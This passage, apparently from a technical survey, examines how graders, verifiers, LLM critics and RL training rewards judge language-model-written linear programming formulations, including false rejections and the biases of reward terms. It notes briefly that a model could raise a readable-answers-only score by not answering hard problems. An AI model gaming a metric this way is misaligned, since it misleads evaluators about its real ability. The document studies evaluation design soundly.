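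The published figures don't show whether the 181 were format failures or broken programs. Zhu and Xu list "successful response without an extractable program" and "execution/export failure" as separate categories but don't give a count for either. Even those counts wouldn't fully separate format failures from broken programs, because a program that crashes and a correct program that never saves a file would both be execution or export failures.

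Each of the 173 problems had a structured description and a concise one. Sonnet produced a readable formulation from 77 of the structured descriptions and 79 of the concise ones. It succeeded on both for 39 problems, on only one for 78, and on neither for 56. If success on one description had nothing to do with success on the other, it would have succeeded on both for about 35 problems, which is close to the actual 39. So the failures probably don't come mainly from certain problems being too hard to code. The pattern would fit formatting slips, careless coding errors, or responses cut off by the output limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The 30-second limit wasn't the cause, because no program reached it.

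Requiring an exported file is reasonable when a grader compares formulations. A value-based grader wouldn't need the file and might have passed some of the 181 programs. Requiring the exact filename is harder to justify if the program saved only one readable file.

Exporting can also change a correct formulation. Suppose an answer divides the pigment limit by three, giving x/3 + 2y/3 ≤ 40/3, and the file keeps six significant digits:

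0.333333x + 0.666667y ≤ 13.3333.

At (8, 16) the left side is 13.333336, slightly above the limit, so the saved formulation excludes a plan that the original allows. Zhu and Xu's program checks the numbers in the file exactly and doesn't try to recover digits lost before export, so it could prove that the saved formulation differs from the reference even though the language model's code was right. Keeping more digits makes the discrepancy smaller, but an exact check would still detect it. Multiplying the constraint by three before export avoids the discrepancy.

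### Parse failures in ConstraintBench

ConstraintBench requires each plan as JSON that follows a schema, which specifies the required fields and their types. It allows up to three retries if a response can't be parsed. Tso and colleagues then count any remaining failure as an infeasible answer and calculate the feasibility rate over all 200 tasks, because they don't want to reward a language model for failing to answer.

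Only 22 of the 1,200 answers failed in this way. In 18 of them, the language model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never wrote an answer. The other four were connection failures and failed retries. So few, if any, of the 22 were correct plans in the wrong format. But "infeasible" is a misleading label for them, because there was no plan to test.

The rule matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 13 of the failures. It produced feasible plans for 98 of the 200 tasks (49.0%), just behind Claude Opus 4.5 with 101 (50.5%). Excluding the failures puts Opus 4.6 ahead, with 98 out of 187 (52.4%) against 101 out of 195 (51.8%) for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 had produced feasible plans for all 13 failed tasks, its rate would have been 55.5%. The rule is reasonable for someone who needs an answer within a fixed budget, but it doesn't measure how well the language model satisfies constraints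 when it does answer.

Names may have caused more doubtful rejections than parsing did. Tso and colleagues report 691 violations in bin packing, mostly references to bins that don't exist, such as "b2-1", and attribute them to invented names. They are right if b2 is a single bin. But if a task offers several identical bins of type b2, "b2-1" is a natural name for the first one, and the plan might be feasible once the grader maps the name to that bin. The published sample prompt is for facility location, so it doesn't show which case applies. The 691 violations come from at most 120 answers, and one naming habit can cause a violation for every item packed. A reviewer could replace the unknown names with permitted ones wherever the meaning is clear, then check the constraints again.

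### Repairs and the errors they admit

Lenient parsing is the easiest fix. The grader can ignore capitalisation, spaces, a final full stop and extra names without much risk. Searching free text for a number is riskier. Suppose a program wrongly values the second paint at 5 euros a litre and prints "Profit: 96 euros. Machine time: 80 minutes." A grader that takes the last number, or looks for the expected 80 anywhere in the text, would accept this wrong answer. Trying both orders of an unlabelled plan is also risky, because the grader would accept a wrong (16, 8) as the correct (8, 16).

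Lenient parsing can itself cause false rejections. If a grader removes commas because some programs print eight thousand as 8,000, it will read a German-style "72,5" as 725. Xin found another problem in a checker that falls back on a relative tolerance of 0.01% when the text doesn't match. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it judged from 10,000 upwards.

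Reading the values from the solver's own objects avoids parsing the printed text. But the grader must then be given the library, the object's name and which run to read, so the code has to follow a naming convention instead of the output. Suppose a correct program breaks ties by first maximising earnings and then maximising the amount of the first paint. The last run's objective value is the amount of paint, 24, so a grader that reads it and expects the earnings, 80, rejects the program. Reading the solver's objects can also hide mistakes in the output. If the solver finds (8, 16) but the program tells the owner to mix 16 litres of the first paint and 8 of the second, the grader accepts an answer that would lose the owner 16 euros.

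A grader can instead ask the language model to reformat its answer once. This can recover a plan with the wrong names, but the language model may also change the plan. Michailidis and colleagues tested a broader version, in which the language model reviewed its program, the output and any error message, then corrected whatever it thought was wrong. After one round, gpt-5.1's detectable errors, such as crashes, misused library functions and timeouts, fell from 19 to 5. Kimi K2's fell from 37 to 16, but the number of its programs that ran and gave a wrong solution or none rose from 17 to 31, so its total failures fell only from 54 to 47. Some programs with detectable errors probably had a faulty formulation too, and some corrections may have introduced new faults.

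When the grader asks a model to reformat its answer, it can send back only the printed answer and the required format, so that the model doesn't get a second attempt at the problem. It shouldn't reveal whether the answer was right. The grader can discard the new version if the numbers have changed, unless the change is a stated unit conversion. Zhu and Xu don't allow reformatting requests, which keeps the comparison simple but counts every answer that reformatting could have recovered as a failure.

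Reporting format failures separately keeps readers from mistaking them for modelling errors, although it doesn't recover any answers. Xin reports how often each checker returns a verdict. One checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewritten answers and accepted all of those, so it needs a better parser. A checker that parses every answer but rejects correct ones needs a better comparison rule instead.

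A score based only on readable answers has a flaw of its own, because a language model can raise it by failing to answer hard problems. The share of ModelEquivBench answers with a feasible set proved equal to the reference's shows how much the denominator matters:

| Share proved equal | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all 346 prompts | 31% | 12% | 24% |
| Of readable answers | 32% | 26% | 43% |

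GPT-5.4 leads on the first measure and Qwen3.5 on the second. Qwen3.5's readable answers may come from easier problems. Comparing the models only on prompts where both gave a readable answer would remove that difference in difficulty, but conventional formulations would still have an advantage in the proofs.

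## Tests that work without a reference model

A benchmark can compare an answer with a reference because someone has already solved the problem. A company that asks a language model to plan next month's paint production usually has no trusted formulation to compare against. The solver's status doesn't show whether the answer is correct either. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, warn of silent failures, in which the code runs and returns a feasible solution to the wrong problem. In the worst case they report, 91.1% of programs returned a feasible solution but only 0.5% were correct.

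Without a reference model, a verifier can test a formulation by changing a number from the problem text, solving again and checking how the optimal value changes. For instance, more pigment should never reduce the workshop's earnings, whatever the best plan is.

### The threshold test

ReLoop looks for missing constraints in this way. According to Li and Hai, it multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and flags the formulation if the optimal value changes by less than 5%, because such a severe cut should worsen the optimal value if the code contains the limit. Flagged code goes back to a language model for repair, while a somewhat larger change only produces a note.

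All three limits in the paint problem pass. But suppose the text also mentions a warehouse that holds 40,000 litres, so a correct formulation includes x + y ≤ 40,000:

| Limit | Cut to | New optimal value | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time, 120 minutes | 0.12 | 0.16 | −99.8% | passes |
| Pigment, 40 grams | 0.04 | 0.08 | −99.9% | passes |
| Sales, 16 litres | 0.016 | 60.04 | −25% | passes |
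| Storage, 40,000 litres | 40 | 80 | 0% | flagged |

The workshop's best plans need at most 32 litres of storage, so even a thousandth of the warehouse is enough. So the test flags a correct formulation, and the repair step may then damage it. A formulation that left out the storage limit would show the same 0% change, so we can't distinguish the two by their optimal values.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. The test flags the correct formulation at any threshold above zero, because its value doesn't change, and flags nothing at a threshold of exactly zero. Li and Hai use a similar example to prove that no threshold can accept every correct model and still catch any faulty ones.

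Limits are often slack in practice. In one example, a bakery chain chooses which of three depots to operate, and the cheapest plan closes the depot at Aston. Cutting Aston's capacity does not change the optimal cost, so the threshold test flags the correct formulation as wrong.

Li and Hai built 326 correct models from the annotations of NL4OPT and ran their own version of the threshold test on them. The test flagged 54.9% of them. They didn't include ReLoop's repair step, so this figure isn't the share of correct models that ReLoop would spoil.

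They also tested discarding flagged models before a vote. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote eight candidates for each problem in MAMO EasyLP, a set of simple LPs. A plain majority vote on optimal values chose a correct value for 43.6% of the problems. When the threshold test removed candidates first, the figure fell to 29.8%, because many of the candidates it removed were correct.

### Tests that a correct model cannot fail

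A test is sound if every correct model passes it. Li and Hai build a set of sound tests, which they call a battery, from the role the problem text gives each number. In the paint problem, 40 grams is a capacity, 2 grams per litre is a rate and 4 euros per litre is a reward. Each role limits how the optimal value can change when that number changes. The battery flagged none of the 326 correct models, so its false rejection rate on similar problems is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

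Three of the tests work as follows.

**Increasing a capacity can't make the optimum worse.** If the workshop gets 60 grams of pigment instead of 40, every plan that was feasible before is still feasible. The correct formulation passes this test, but the one that wrongly uses the equation x + 2y = 40 fails because it becomes infeasible at 60 grams. The test accepts an unchanged optimum, so it doesn't reject a correct model when the extra capacity isn't needed, as with a warehouse that is already large enough.

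**Extreme resource use.** If a litre of the first paint needed a million grams of pigment, the workshop would make almost none of it, so the optimal value should be almost 64, the value with x fixed at zero. The correct formulation gives 64.000016. Now suppose the code has swapped the two paints' pigment needs and contains 2x + y ≤ 40. The million then replaces the coefficient of y, and the optimal value becomes 40. The same code still gives 64 with x fixed at zero, and the mismatch reveals the error.

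**Exchange two similar products.** Leave out the sales limit, so that each paint has only a profit, a machine time and a pigment need. If the two paints trade all three numbers, the problem is the same except for the names, and its optimal value must stay at 80. Suppose the code makes the first paint's pigment need ten times too large:

10x + 2y ≤ 40.

This formulation also returns 80, with the plan (0, 20), so a comparison of optimal values accepts it. After the exchange, the code has 20x + y ≤ 40 and its optimal value is about 61.3, which reveals the error. Changing one number at a time wouldn't normally reveal it, because the code behaves like a correct model of a paint that needs 10 grams per litre.

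The mathematical guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but the program has to approximate. For the test with a prohibitive cost or rate, the program solves at two very large values and checks that the remaining difference is shrinking fast enough. Li and Hai constructed correct models with cost ratios of ten billion or more that failed this check. Larger test values fixed these failures, and few word problems contain such ratios.

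### What the guarantee costs

A battery that never flagged anything would also be sound, so its false rejection rate means little without its detection rate. Li and Hai put one error at a time into the correct models. With the annotated formulation available, the battery caught 56.1% of 3,361 errors in what they call the core classes:

| Inserted error | Threshold test | Battery with the annotated formulation | Battery without it |
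|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality reversed | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 86.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 62.9% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Objective term dropped | 89.8% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Maximise and minimise swapped | 56.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No error | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The headline figure of 56.1% therefore overstates what a company could expect, because it relies on the annotated formulation, which is a kind of reference model. Without one, the battery catches only about 29% of the core errors, judging by the table's figures.

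The annotation lets the battery test for omissions by setting a capacity to zero. If this makes the annotated formulation infeasible, the model must become infeasible too. For example, if the workshop had promised a customer 5 litres of paint, no correct formulation could have a solution with zero pigment. A formulation that omitted the pigment limit would still have one, and would fail the test. For 270 of the omissions, the annotated formulation met the condition for this kind of test, and the battery detected them all.

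Without the annotation, nothing in the battery specifies that zero pigment should make the problem infeasible. The paint formulation without a machine-time limit passes every test, for example. Its optimal value stays at 80 when the 120 minutes change, but a sound test can't reject it for that, because a correct model would behave the same way if the limit were slack. Li and Hai partly compensate by rejecting, before testing, any model that omits a number extracted from the text. This rule could cause a false rejection if the extraction step lists a number that the problem doesn't need.

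Even with the annotation, the battery misses some differences. It caught none of the 326 models with a doubled objective, which is a harmless change, and none of the 326 with an added constraint that never affected the optimum on the tested data. An unnecessary constraint of this second kind, such as a 5,000-litre cap on production, has no effect now but could give the wrong plan after the workshop expands.

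The battery can still catch errors that a comparison of optimal values misses. It caught 40.4% of the 1,321 inserted errors that left the optimal value unchanged, though again with the annotated formulation available.

### When the text is misread

The guarantee also assumes that the verifier reads the text correctly. On ordinary problems, a language model must extract the numbers and label the role of each, and a wrong label can make a correct formulation fail.

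Suppose the second paint's pigment need, 2 grams per litre, is mislabelled as a capacity. The battery then checks that the optimum stays the same or improves when this number rises. But raising it to 3 grams lowers the workshop's best earnings from 80 euros to about 71, so the battery flags the formulation even though it responded correctly.

This happened often with the models that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for NL4OPT. Of 562 formulations with the correct optimal value, the battery flagged 155. A language model reviewed each case against the text, and people then checked all the suspected violations, all the uncertain cases and a sample of the rest:

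| Finding | Formulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The defect that the test reported | 5 | 3.2% |
| Some other defect | 31 | 20.0% |
| No defect | 119 | 76.8% |

So only 36 of the 155 flagged formulations were defective, and in 31 of those cases the test reported the wrong defect. At most 526 of the 562 formulations were correct, so the battery flagged at least 22% of the correct ones. The 0.0% from the annotated models doesn't apply to a system that reads the text by itself.

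Li and Hai reduce these errors by comparing each number's label with where the code uses the number. When the two don't match, as when a number labelled "capacity" appears as a coefficient, they skip the tests that depend on the label. This cut the flags on NL4OPT formulations with the correct value from 155 to 13. The battery also caught a smaller share of formulations with the wrong value, 15.9% instead of 27.6%, because a mismatch between label and code is sometimes a real mistake.

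### Language models as critics

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the answer is right. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such checks. In the structure check, one model describes the formulation in words, and another compares this description with the structure expected from the problem text. In the solution check, one model explains the solver's plan and another judges whether it makes sense. The prompt for the solution check also asks whether the plan is optimal. The solver has already determined this for the formulation it received, and a language model that tries to work it out again can make arithmetic mistakes.

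Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, describe such a mistake in their reproduction of Opt-Verifier. The task was to assign five construction companies to five stores at the lowest cost. The returned assignment cost 7 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 34, and a formal check proved that no assignment in the model was cheaper. The critic rejected it and proposed an alternative with costs of 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6. The critic gave the total as 34, but these costs add up to 37. Even if the total had been 34, the alternative would only have matched the original, so the critic would still have had no reason to reject the original.

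A single case can't show how common such errors are, but Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole system on 18,204 outputs. The number of correct answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, although 511 originally correct answers became wrong. That is a good result if the only goal is more correct answers. The structure check also flagged 58.2% of the outputs whose written mathematics and code matched exactly. Some of those flags may be right, because the mathematics and code can contain the same mistake, so this figure is not a false rejection rate.

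Liu and colleagues report much better figures. Their full system solved 96.5% of NL4Opt, compared with 64.6% for the same language model with a plain prompt. They also tested the two checks separately on problems from IndustryOR and report precision, the share of flags that are right:

| Check | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Solution | 93% | 91% | 86% |

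These percentages are weak evidence about false rejection because each difficulty level had 10 correct models and 90 that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A check that flagged all 100 would have a precision of 90%. The best result, 93%, is what a check would score if it flagged all 90 faulty models and seven of the ten correct ones. A precision of 83% would mean that the check caught at most about 50 of the 90 faulty models, since there were only ten correct ones to flag by mistake, yet the paper describes the share caught as high. The paper's text also calls the figures "accuracy", so the precision label may be wrong, but flagging everything would score 90% on accuracy too.

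Li and Hai give more useful numbers for simpler critics, which read the problem and the formulation and answer "correct" or "incorrect". They used 132 altered models and 60 correct ones:

| Critic | Altered models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

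A stronger language model clearly helps, and so does asking it several times. Most of DeepSeek-V4-flash's false alarms came from requiring whole numbers where the annotation allowed fractions. Some of these requirements might be reasonable readings of the text, for instance if the quantity is a number of buses.

The wording of the request also affects how many answers a critic flags. When Zhang and colleagues asked a critic for one overall judgment of a model and its plan, it flagged 9 of 876 correct answers and only 11 of 576 wrong ones. When they asked it to review the model line by line, it flagged 373 of the correct answers and 410 of the wrong ones. The line-by-line review was still useful for repairs. After further checks, the system adopted 231 of the resulting revisions, and the number of correct answers among them rose from 134 to 174.

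A critic that raises many false alarms can thus be useful for advice even if it is poor for grading. In Li and Hai's trials, DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 35.6% of the Qwen formulations that had the correct value. Yet using it to choose among the eight candidates gave the best accuracy on NL4OPT, 43.9% compared with 39.3% for a majority vote. Li and Hai suggest acting on the battery's flags first and treating the critic's flags as advisory. On the test models, this combination caught 98.1% of the detectable errors, and all the false alarms were among the advisory flags.

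A program can also check some of the critic's objections. If the critic claims that a better plan exists, the verifier can require the critic to state the plan, then add up the cost itself. In the store problem, that sum would have been 37, and the verifier could have dismissed the objection without another call to a language model.

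## Solver feedback and reference matching as training rewards

When developers train a language model with a grader, each verdict also affects the model's later answers. In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model writes several answers to one problem and a program scores each. A training step then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

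The size of each push is the answer's advantage. In the version that Lu and colleagues use for PEARL, the model writes eight answers per problem, and the advantage of an answer with reward R is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose five of eight programs for the paint problem return 80 euros and receive a reward of 1.2, while the other three return something else and receive 0.2. The mean reward is 0.825, so each of the five has an advantage of about +0.72 and each of the three about −1.21. If one of the three was correct, training discourages it as strongly as the two wrong ones. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

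### How much of the reference the training uses

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce the whole of a trusted reference, both formulation and program, one token at a time. Suppose the reference writes the limit on machine time as 4x + 3y ≤ 120. Training raises the probability of "≤" after "3y". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so "+" becomes less likely. The model is then less likely to write 4x + 3y + s₁ = 120, which is equally correct if s₁ is a nonnegative slack variable. No grader rejects this version, but the model gets no credit for it because training only rewards matching the reference.

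A reward for matching a reference model uses less of the reference, because the language model writes its own answer and any text around the formulation is acceptable. How far the formulation can differ from the reference depends on the comparison. An isomorphism test would give no reward to a formulation that adds a slack variable, but a proof that the feasible sets are equal after projection would earn it the reward. A reward for matching the stored optimal value uses only one number from the reference. A reward can also measure whether a plan is feasible and how good it is, without a stored answer.

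Four recent systems all reward the right value:

- Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, train a system called SIRL and describe it as the first use of verifiable rewards for optimisation modelling.
- Guan and colleagues call their method OMSO. It needs only problems and their answers, with no reference programs.
- PEARL lets the model run code and revise it over several turns. It has at most eight turns, including the one in which it gives its final answer.
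- Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, present OPT-Zero, in which one language model alternates between writing problems and solving them.

### What the rewards pay for

SIRL, OMSO and PEARL add up points for separate achievements:

| System | Format | Code runs | Right value | Tolerance on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
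| OMSO | up to 1 | none | 1 | 0.0001, absolute or relative |
| PEARL | up to 0.3 | none | 1 | 0.001 |

In a second training stage, SIRL adds a bonus of 1 for answers that have the right value and use techniques Chen and colleagues consider advanced. These are yes-or-no variables, nonlinear terms, and the "Big-M" method, which uses a large constant to switch a constraint on or off.

OPT-Zero scores the written formulation and the code separately, and combines them as

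R = w₁ · (formulation score) + w₂ · (code score).

To score the formulation, the grader builds it in a solver from the declared variables, objective and constraints. To score the code, it runs the program. If either one gives a result, its score is

w · ν + (1 − w),

where ν is 1 if the value is within 1% of the stored one and 0 otherwise. A program that runs but returns the wrong value therefore still earns 1 − w. Code that fails earns 0.1, and a formulation that fails one of the earlier checks earns between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on how far it got.

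The published gains are large:

| System | Starting model | Before training | After training | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6% | 62.1% | 5 |
| OMSO | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 60.5% | 5 |
| PEARL | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.2% | 69.7% | 8 |
| OPT-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.9% (for Qwen3-8B) | 81.6% | 6 |

Each percentage is the share of problems with the right value, averaged over benchmarks. The rows aren't comparable because the benchmarks, tolerances and solver libraries differ. OPT-Zero's "before" figure is only a rough baseline because it is for Qwen3-8B, a related model that had already learned to follow instructions. PEARL's 47.5-point gain includes the benefit of running code. Its starting model scores 36.3% with the same tools but no training, so training accounts for about 33 of those points.

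These are also gains in value matching, not necessarily in correct modelling. The experts in *OptArgus* found many faulty formulations among the SIRL answers that returned the stored value, and a reward based only on the value would leave such errors uncorrected. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, which learned by imitation, had an even larger share of faulty formulations.

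### Three correct answers under each signal

The paint problem shows which correct answers each signal would discourage. Suppose three language models each write a correct program. The first returns (24, 8), while the reference returns (8, 16). The second adds the slack variable s₁ to the machine-time limit. The third maximises 200x + 400y, in cents, which is acceptable because the question asks only for the mixing plan.

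| Training signal | Alternative optimum | Slack variable | Objective in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the reference text | no effect | becomes less likely | becomes less likely |
| Match with the reference's coefficients | full reward | no reward | no reward |
| SIRL, OMSO and PEARL | full reward | full reward | no reward for the value |
| OPT-Zero | full reward | full reward | partial reward |
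| Quality of the plan | full reward | full reward | full reward |

Training a model to imitate a reference program does not affect whether its code returns an alternative optimum, because the program doesn't specify a plan. The solver picks one when the code runs. Lu and colleagues state that their scorer compares objective values so that it accepts different optimal solutions.

The program that answers in cents could divide by 100 before printing. This should work with OMSO, which uses the value that the program reports. PEARL's scorer adds its own code to read the objective from the solver, where it would still find 8,000. Lu and colleagues say that any transformed objective must be converted back before the comparison, but converting only the printed value would not change the value their scorer reads.

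In OPT-Zero, converting the result to euros earns a full score for the code but not for the formulation. The code prints 80, but the declared formulation still has an optimum of 8,000. With the made-up weights w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the answer earns 0.6. It would earn 1 if it used euros throughout and 0.2 without the conversion. A wrong program that runs also earns 0.2, so the partial reward doesn't distinguish it from a correct answer in cents.

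OPT-Zero's looser tolerance helps one kind of correct answer. A program that breaks ties with a small penalty may report 79.92 instead of 80. OPT-Zero accepts this because it is within 1%, but the other three rewards reject it unless the program recalculates the earnings and reports them in a form the scorer reads.

OPT-Zero also limits how the model can write its formulation. The grader requires explicit declarations in a prescribed notation, though it repairs some departures, such as 3x written without a multiplication sign. It accepts only linear objectives and constraints, so a correct nonlinear formulation fails the check even if its code returns the right value.

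### Format terms and bonuses

A format reward gives the model something to learn before it can solve any problems, and teaches it to produce code that the grader can find. In OMSO, each of four tags earns 0.125 if it appears exactly once, and the correct overall arrangement earns another 0.5. Guan and colleagues report that the format reward levelled off early in training while the reward for correct values kept rising.

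The reward penalises correct answers with untidy formatting. If a correct OMSO program lacks its closing code tag, the grader can't extract it, and the answer earns only 0.375 for the three remaining tags. A well-formatted answer that returns the wrong value earns 1. Penalising bad formatting is sensible for a deployed system that needs to extract the code, but it means a low reward doesn't necessarily indicate bad modelling.

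PEARL's format term can penalise correct answers produced without running code. An answer gets 0.2 if the grader can extract the final code, and another 0.1 if the response contains tool-output tags. Suppose all eight answers to an easy problem are correct, but the model ran code first for only four of them. Those four get 1.3 and the others 1.2. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.053, so the advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94.

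If four answers are right and four are wrong, all in the same format, the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, but the advantages are again +0.94 and −0.94, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in scale. On problems that the model always solves, a bonus of 0.1 for tool tags therefore affects the advantages as much as the full reward of 1 for a correct value does elsewhere. This makes a correct answer that didn't need a tool less likely. Lu and colleagues found that tool use settled early in training, which fits this account, though running its code also helped the model by letting it fix errors.

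SIRL's bonus applies to the formulation itself. The ordinary paint formulation has no yes-or-no variables and earns at most 3.5. A version that represents the number of full tins in binary digits earns 4.5 if it returns 80, though it is harder to read and no more correct. If the check only looks for yes-or-no variables in the exported file, adding one that does nothing would also earn the bonus. The bonus therefore favours one style among correct answers, although it doesn't reward resemblance to a reference.

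Chen and colleagues tested the bonus by training with each stage's reward alone:

| Reward | NL4OPT | MAMO EasyLP | MAMO ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without bonus, then with it | 96.3% | 90.0% | 62.1% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Without bonus throughout | 96.7% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| With bonus throughout | 92.2% | 88.3% | 58.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

The bonus seems to help on harder problems, which often need yes-or-no variables, and to hurt on NL4OPT when it applies from the start. Some of the differences are small. IndustryOR has 100 problems, so the gap between 27% and 28% is one problem.

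### Holding the formulation close to an earlier model

Reinforcement learning can make a language model produce strange or broken text, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' probabilities. Chen and colleagues use a variant they call Partial KL, which applies the penalty to the written formulation and the solver code but not to the reasoning that comes before them.

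For each token in those two segments, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier one. The penalty is

0.005 × (ρ − log ρ − 1).

The penalty is zero if the probability hasn't changed. If the probability has doubled, the expression in brackets is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31, and if it has halved, 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The model therefore incurs a penalty for a change in either direction, whether or not the new formulation is correct.

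The penalty's effect on variety depends on which earlier model it refers to. The paper calls this model the reference policy, which suggests the starting model, but uses a symbol that normally means the version that wrote the current batch of answers. A penalty tied to the starting model preserves that model's habits throughout training, whereas one tied to the version that wrote the current batch only slows each change.

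Suppose the starting model writes "+" for a slack variable in 1% of its answers and "≤" in the rest. Raising "+" to 50% gives ρ = 50 and a penalty of about 0.23 on that token, compared with a reward of 2 for the right value. Training can still make the change, but only if the slack version brings a clear benefit. If the starting model uses both versions equally often, the same penalty discourages training from settling on one of them. Partial KL therefore pulls answers towards the benchmark's reference only where the starting model already writes like it.

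Chen and colleagues didn't measure how varied the formulations were. They compared accuracy and the share of programs that ran and returned a valid result:

| Penalty | MAMO ComplexLP: right / ran | IndustryOR: right / ran | OptMATH: right / ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation and code only | 62.1% / 97.2% | 33.0% / 96.0% | 29.0% / 88.1% |
| Whole answer | 58.3% / 97.6% | 30.0% / 95.0% | 26.9% / 89.1% |
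| None | 57.8% / 94.8% | 29.0% / 87.0% | 27.5% / 72.5% |

In one of their examples, the variety that the penalty removed was broken code. The task was to produce 2,000 units on four machines, each with a set-up cost if the factory uses it. The model trained without a penalty multiplied each set-up cost by the condition "x > 0". A person would understand this, but the solver's Python library doesn't allow such a comparison, so the program crashed. The model trained with Partial KL used the conventional yes-or-no variable for each machine.

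OMSO's penalty has a weight of only 0.001, and PEARL has no penalty in its main runs, though its model can read an error message and repair the code before answering.

### Where the stored value comes from

If the stored value is wrong, a value reward rejects every correct answer to that problem. Guan and colleagues obtained their values by running the reference programs of an existing dataset. Lu and colleagues combined a cleaned public collection with about 3,800 problems that experts had checked. SIRL and OPT-Zero generate their values largely automatically, in ways that make the reward depend again on the structure of a formulation.

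SIRL labels each problem by having a language model answer it in ten slightly different roles. For each answer, a program counts how many of the ten agree with it on the optimal value, on whether to maximise or minimise, on the number of binary variables and on the number of other integer variables. The answer's score is the sum of the square roots of these four counts. The program stores the optimal value from the highest-scoring answer as the label.

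A correct answer with an unusual structure can lose this vote. In the golf-cart problem, the correct answer is 29 carts. Suppose four answers use whole numbers and return 29. Three allow fractions of a cart and return 28.57, and another three also allow fractions but make different mistakes. All ten agree on minimising and on having no yes-or-no variables, so the result depends only on how many answers share the same value and how many agree on whether to use whole numbers. On these two counts, 29 scores √4 + √4 = 4 and 28.57 scores √3 + √6 ≈ 4.18, so the wrong value wins even though more answers returned 29.

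On average, however, counting structure helped. With five answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, the vote gave the right value for 45.0% of benchmark problems, compared with 42.2% for a vote on values alone. With ten answers, the figures were 46.3% and 44.4%. These accuracies are far too low for a training set, and Chen and colleagues add other checks, repairs and filters. They don't report how many stored values in the final set are wrong.

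OPT-Zero's problem writer produces a story, a formulation and code, and the stored value is the optimum of that formulation. The reward for writing a problem requires a formulation that the solver can solve, is lower if the code returns a different value, and favours constraints that share variables. None of these checks compares the story with the formulation. Suppose the story limits pigment to 40 grams, which makes the correct optimum 80, but the formulation omits the limit and has an optimum of 100. An answer that follows the story and returns 80 would then fail, while one that also omits the limit would pass.

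Filters that favour difficult problems can make this worse. If one of eight attempts at the faulty paint problem returns 100, its solve rate is 12.5%. OPT-Zero then classifies it as hard, and hard problems receive half of the sampling weight in training. Jiang and colleagues discard problems that no attempt solves, which removes some of the bad labels but not this one.

SIRL removed problems that a larger model solved in at least eight of ten attempts, then drew 10,000 training problems from the roughly 70,000 left. This filter could raise the share of problems with wrong stored values. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidates have wrong values and the filter removes 600 problems, all with correct values, the share rises from 5% to 12.5%. Reviewing a sample of the hardest problems by hand would show whether this happens in practice.

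### Rewards without a stored optimum

A grader that can test plans against trusted constraints doesn't need a stored optimal value to assign a reward. It can give an infeasible plan 0 and a feasible plan a reward proportional to its quality. For the paint problem, (24, 8) and (8, 16) would each receive 80/80 = 1, while (20, 5) would receive 60/80 = 0.75.

Dividing by 80 is unnecessary when training compares answers within a group. Suppose three feasible plans earn 80, 80 and 60, and a fourth gets 0 because it is infeasible. Dividing all four rewards by 80 also divides their mean and standard deviation by 80, so the advantages stay the same. The grader can therefore use the earnings as rewards, which is useful for large problems whose optimum nobody knows.

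This reward accepts all three correct answers above because the grader recomputes the earnings from the plan in its own units. The language model must still print the plan in a form that the grader can translate. However, the reward also gives some wrong formulations nearly full marks. If the sales limit is 5 litres, a formulation that wrongly requires full tins earns 72 euros instead of 72.5, so its reward is 99.3% of the maximum. Like any check of a single plan, this reward also gives a faulty formulation full marks if the solver happens to return a correct plan.

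Another design tests the formulation with plans whose status the grader already knows. It fixes each plan in the generated formulation and asks the solver whether the constraints allow it. Some plans are feasible, and each of the others breaks exactly one rule:

| Plan (x, y) | Rule it breaks | Complete formulation | Machine-time limit missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | none | allows | allows |
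| (29, 5) | machine time | forbids | allows |
| (14, 14) | pigment | forbids | forbids |
| (2, 18) | sales | forbids | forbids |

The complete formulation gives the right result on all four plans and the faulty one on three, so their rewards could be 1 and 0.75. Comparing optimal values would give both full marks. Slack variables cause no trouble because the solver can fill in their values. The test ignores the objective, so it can handle an objective in cents, but it would have to be combined with a test of the objective.

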